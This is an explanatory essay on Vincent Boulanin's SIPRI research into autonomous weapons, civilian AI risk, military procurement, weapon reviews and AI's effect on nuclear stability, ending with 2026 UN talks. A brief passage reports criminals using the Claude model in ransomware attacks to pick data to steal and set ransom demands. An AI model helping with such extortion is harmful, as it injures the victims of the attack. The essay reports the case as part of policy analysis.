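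A commander who deliberately programs an AWS to attack civilians would be guilty under existing law. More likely, a commander will fail to check whether civilians are nearby, or ignore signs that the weapon may perform badly there. Lawyers disagree about whether such recklessness is enough for a war crime, and failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself. They also disagree about whether a supervisor who sees an unlawful attack coming and does not stop it is criminally liable. Human supervision may therefore put someone in a position to prevent harm without making them clearly liable for failing to do so.

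Bo and colleagues found that autonomy could help or hinder investigators. Digital logs might record who gave the weapon which instructions, but opaque software might hide why the weapon attacked. They recommended that states set out in advance who must do what, and when, during development and use. This would help to prevent and investigate violations.

In *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability*, Boulanin and Bo (2023) wrote that if states ban some AWS, the ban should cover features that make it impossible to trace the cause of an incident, which "could include unexplainable machine learning algorithms". They also wrote that the machine learning then used to recognise targets was not explainable. Taken literally, the proposal might rule out many of the drones with machine vision that Russia and Ukraine have since put into service. It may also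 be stricter than accountability requires. An investigator who cannot explain why the software chose a target might still establish who launched the weapon, what tests it had passed and whether anyone had checked for civilians.

### Comparison with the GGE's text

Like the 2020 report, the description of AWS that the GGE adopted in September 2026 starts from a weapon that attacks without an operator intervening. It is narrower in one way, because it also refers to killing. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac rejected "lethal" as a label in 2021, for the same reason that most states gave four years later.

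The chair's phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which most states accepted in 2025, is also close to the 2020 finding that no single mix of controls suits every attack. The phrase alone is too general to guide a commander, and the three kinds of control are one way to make it specific. They would not settle the dispute between Austria and the United States over whether the law already requires such control.

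None of this shows that the report influenced the text. The three controls came largely from what armed forces already did, and Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States had submitted their own papers on the subject before 2020. Boulanin and colleagues noted in 2021 that the GGE chair's summary of the previous year's discussions included some elements of their findings, but states could have reached similar conclusions on their own.

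The two texts may differ most over operators who approve every target without looking. The GGE's description depends on whether the weapon can act without an operator intervening, so it might not cover a weapon that can fire only after such an operator presses a button. Boulanin and colleagues would regard that weapon as effectively autonomous.

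## What does Boulanin want governments and AI developers to do?

Boulanin wants AI developers to look for harmful uses of their work before they release it. He wants governments to build their promises about military AI into the contracts and legal reviews for new systems. He has been much less definite about a treaty. In his signed reports, he and his co-authors describe what limits on autonomous weapons could include, but they do not say whether states should make those limits law.

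### A treaty or something weaker

The 2020 report with the ICRC left open what form its limits should take. States could write them into a treaty, agree on them as standards or treat them as best practice. At the launch, SIPRI (2020) presented the findings as "concrete control measures for an international policy response", which fits any of these. A treaty would legally bind the states that join it, whereas a government could abandon a political standard without breaking any law, and each armed force could choose which best practices to adopt.

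The ICRC has since asked for a treaty, but Boulanin did not commit himself to that request by putting his name to the joint report. In a 2021 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he proposed a way to regulate military AI, but regulation can mean national rules or shared standards as well as a treaty. In 2023, he and Marta Bo advised on what a ban should cover if states agreed on one. He does not say in any of these publications whether he personally thinks states should conclude a treaty. That may be because his job includes briefing delegates on both sides of the question.

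His SIPRI colleague Alexander Blanchard has been more outspoken. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard describes policymakers as stuck on whether to negotiate a binding treaty and urges them to "embrace nuance". He and Netta Goussac also wrote SIPRI's September 2025 report on multilateral policy for AWS. Boulanin directs the programme in which Goussac works, but he does not necessarily share his colleagues' positions.

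### Civilian research

The 2017 survey advised against controls on basic research. Without such controls, researchers themselves have to notice when their work becomes dangerous. Boulanin took up this idea in a 2020 report with Luke Richards and Kolja Brockmann on responsible innovation, the practices researchers and companies use to identify and reduce their technology's potential harms before it spreads.

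Boulanin returned to the subject five years later in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink 2025), which drew on three years of meetings and the views of more than 200 experts. He and his co-authors thought diplomats were overlooking civilian AI. The CCW and the REAIM summits deal with military systems. The negotiators of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, largely left out how someone might turn civilian AI into a weapon, because military uses were beyond their remit.

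The paper sorts the risks by how the harm comes about. Misuse means deliberately using a technology in a harmful way its makers did not intend. In the last days of Slovakia's 2023 election campaign, for example, a fake recording appeared in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud. The candidate lost, though people still debate whether the recording decided the result, and nobody has firmly established that Russia helped make it. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model Claude in ransomware attacks to choose which data to steal and how much ransom to demand.

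Accidents can happen even when everyone uses the technology as intended. Chatbots make factual errors, and these errors accumulate online. Boulanin and his co-authors worry that this could weaken public trust in a crisis. After a large cyberattack, for example, a government might struggle to calm people who no longer believe official information and are blaming a particular country. Structural risks are AI's unintended effects on society as a whole.

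Boulanin and his co-authors distinguish AI from ordinary goods that people misuse, such as the Toyota pick-up trucks favoured by the terrorist group ISIS. They argue that AI lets less skilled people carry out sophisticated attacks and lets attackers work on a much larger scale. It may also create new ways to do harm. In one experiment, researchers showed that generative AI could design new toxic molecules.

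The report's recommendations differ by audience:

- Academics should teach responsible innovation in technical courses and consider social effects in peer review.
- Large AI companies should explain how they assess risks, make it safer for outsiders to test their models and help to develop better tests.
- Smaller companies should use the guidance available online and ask third parties to help them find risks.
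- Governments should support education, build national facilities for independent testing and help smaller companies with the work.
- International organisations should coordinate with one another and help states pool their resources for testing.

Boulanin and colleagues say that using such practices systematically could prevent or reduce most of the risks they describe. They base this judgement on consultation and desk research, not measurement, and the experts they consulted disagreed about how likely and severe the risks were. Smaller companies commonly told them that military or malicious uses were rarely a top priority. The large companies did more, but inconsistently, and some were more open about their methods than others.

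A developer's intentions may achieve little, as one of the report's own examples shows. DJI, the largest maker of commercial drones, publicly opposes turning its products into weapons, yet armed forces have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine. Even a company that refuses to sell to armies may have no control over a drone once a shop has sold it. Responsible innovation is likely to work better for AI that a company runs on its own servers, where it can watch for abuse and close accounts.

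Boulanin and his co-authors do not think developers can manage these risks alone. They call risk management a "collective action problem", because a company that spends time and money on precautions may lose ground to one that does not. They conclude that governments need to set minimum standards so that companies compete on equal terms. Their main recommendations do not go as far. Education, testing facilities and advice would help companies that want to manage the risks, but would not require any company to do so.

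### Buying military AI

In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that states can use military purchasing to carry out their legal obligations and political commitments, but only if they deliberately design the process for that purpose. During procurement, officials specify how people and machines will work together, lawyers review the system, and others check that it performs as it should (SIPRI 2026).

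A defence ministry buying a loitering weapon could apply the 2020 report's three kinds of control by requiring that operators be able to call off an attack, that the weapon search for no more than an hour, and that its software accept only certain types of target. These requirements are easier to meet while engineers are still designing the weapon. They also make a political promise enforceable, because a supplier that ignores them breaches its contract.

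States are already changing their procurement rules, mainly to acquire AI faster. Goussac and Boulanin see this as an opportunity to add safeguards, though a ministry focused on speed might equally use the reform to remove checks. They recommend that states adapt procurement to their commitments on responsible AI, publish what they expect from suppliers, and include procurement in international discussions. Publishing these expectations would let companies plan for them and let outsiders compare different countries' requirements.

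The approach depends on the buyer. A government that does not want restrictions will not write them into a contract, and a small country buying a finished product may have little influence over its design. Armed groups that adapt civilian drones have no procurement rules.

There has been some progress on the third recommendation. When UN member states met in June 2026 to discuss military AI, one session dealt with sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning, and Goussac spoke on the panel. *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the agenda from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), asked delegates what expertise a state needs "to make informed procurement choices".

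### Legal reviews before deployment

Unlike most of Boulanin's other proposals, Article 36 reviews are already a legal obligation for many states. A party to Additional Protocol I that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons, and no international body checks the result.

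Boulanin's first paper on weapon reviews, in 2015, dealt with weapons that have autonomous features. According to SIPRI's summary, it called on states to cooperate more and share information about their reviews. In 2017, he and Verbruggen published a report on Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies.

Learning systems make these reviews harder. Someone testing an artillery shell can fire a sample and expect the rest of the batch to behave similarly. An engineer who trains software to recognise tanks does not write the rules it follows, so reading the code will not reveal how it will respond to an unfamiliar scene. Testers can try only some combinations of weather, terrain and camouflage, and an enemy will look for the ones they missed.

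Software updates also complicate legal reviews. If an army retrains a drone's software every few weeks on new footage, the drone in the field is no longer exactly the one its lawyers approved, and the lawyers have to decide how much change calls for a new review. One solution is to freeze the software before the review and treat each significant update as a new version, but that slows the adaptation that makes machine learning attractive in war.

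Sharing information would help states with little experience of such tests, but armed forces would have to tell others where their weapons fail. That is probably why states are more willing to exchange procedures than results. Even a good review only assesses the weapon in its expected use, so the commander still has to judge each attack.

### AI and nuclear weapons

The 2019–2020 work on nuclear risk dealt with a different danger, that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if no machine controlled a launch. SIPRI held workshops in Stockholm, Colombo and New York, and another with a Chinese institute, CICIR. In 2019, Boulanin edited the first of three volumes of regional perspectives, on the Euro-Atlantic area. Colleagues edited the volumes on East Asia and South Asia. Boulanin then led the project's final report, published in June 2020.

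Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. AI could weaken that confidence by helping an enemy find mobile missiles or submarines. A government that feared losing these weapons might keep them on higher alert or plan to launch them earlier. It might do so even if it was wrong to believe that the enemy's technology worked. AI could also speed up the analysis of warnings and the pace of conventional fighting, leaving leaders less time to recognise a false alarm.

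*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020) warned that competition in military AI and premature adoption of AI in nuclear forces could make the use of nuclear weapons more likely. It proposed AI-specific measures to reduce the risk, including more openness between nuclear-armed states and discussion of limits on AI in nuclear forces. However, a state that reveals how its early-warning system works may also reveal how to deceive it.

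SIPRI (2025) found that efforts to govern AI in nuclear weapons still centred on keeping a "human in the loop" in command and control. France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of the critical actions. In December 2025, however, all three voted against a General Assembly resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that include AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against it, so six of the nine nuclear-armed states opposed it.

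The three governments that voted against the resolution do not necessarily support automated launches. The resolution is broader than the 2022 promise because it covers whole command and communication systems, and they may have objected to its other provisions. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an April assessment from the Indian think tank ORF, called the resolution a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

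Human control also does not fully solve the 2020 problem. A president with a few minutes to judge a warning that AI helped produce still makes the decision, but may have little basis for doubting the warning.

### AI agents, chemical weapons and the 2026 meetings

Boulanin's recent public appearances have dealt more with advanced civilian AI. At the third REAIM summit, in Spain on 4–5 February 2026, he joined a panel on AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision. According to SIPRI, he discussed whether agents pose fundamentally new challenges for international security and which concerns policymakers should prioritize, but its summary does not list those concerns. The ransomware case in the 2025 report suggests one reason for concern, since the criminals let the model make some decisions that would otherwise have needed a skilled accomplice.

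The June 2026 meeting in Geneva was the first UN meeting devoted to military AI in general. The General Assembly had convened it through a separate December 2025 resolution, adopted by 167 votes to 5. SIPRI reported that Boulanin spoke there twice. On a panel about AI and other technologies, he discussed how people could misuse AI to help produce weapons, including chemical and biological ones. The toxic-molecule experiment illustrates this concern, although someone with a design on a computer would still have to obtain the materials, make the substance and find a way to spread it.

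In a statement to the session on next steps, he also made three observations about the governance of autonomous weapons and what AI means for international peace and security. The session's agenda was for delegates to discuss which issues should come first, where future talks should take place and how to avoid duplicating existing ones.

The participants did not agree on an answer. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that they considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and the United States did not attend. Most participants thought further consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador suggested that states prepare follow-up steps for the General Assembly in the autumn.

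The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) described the exchanges as a possible start for a single permanent UN forum, but predicted that the great powers' reluctance would make this difficult. Such a forum could address Boulanin's complaint that diplomats discuss civilian and military AI separately, but states would first have to widen its subject beyond military AI.

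### Could voluntary measures get in the way of binding rules?

Many of these proposals rely on voluntary action or on help from industry. Critics of that approach warn that governments can use voluntary programmes as a reason to put off legislation or a treaty, and that companies that help to write standards can steer them towards what they already do. The second problem is known as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the rules meant to restrain it. Two of Boulanin's SIPRI colleagues, Blanchard and Laura Bruun, published an essay on it in November 2026.

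The REAIM summits give critics some support. States produced a call to action in 2023, a blueprint in 2024 and REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) in February 2026. It declares that "the time has come to take steps towards operationalization" of the earlier principles, so after three years of summits states still had to put those principles into practice. The German technology site Heise's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that only 35 of about 80 states signed the latest text.

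Industry is also helping to write the next set of standards. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research, UNIDIR (2026), is developing a framework for responsible behaviour by companies that supply military AI. It has told them that taking part entails no binding commitments but will be "critical to the framework's ultimate utility and effectiveness". Companies know things about their systems that regulators need to learn, but they also have a financial interest in standards that are easy to meet, so it matters who else takes part and who makes the final decision. The campaign group Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI in the military* (2026) calls on companies to stop supplying AI for the use of force until there are rules.

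The claim that voluntary measures delay a treaty is harder to prove. The Associated Press reported that Russia's opposition weakened the CCW's November 2026 agreement, and nothing suggests that Russia would have accepted a treaty without the REAIM texts. Voluntary measures may give states that already oppose binding rules a convenient excuse without causing their opposition. The danger is greater with undecided governments, which might settle for a declaration instead of supporting a treaty.

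The objection also applies to some of Boulanin's proposals more than others. Article 36 reviews are already a legal duty for many states, and procurement conditions bind a supplier once it signs. The objection applies most to responsible innovation, because a company can adopt the language and change very little. Boulanin and his co-authors partly accept this criticism when they write that self-governance will not be enough. The independent testing they call for would at least let outsiders see whether a company had kept its promises, provided that governments gave the testers access and the company could not choose which results to publish.
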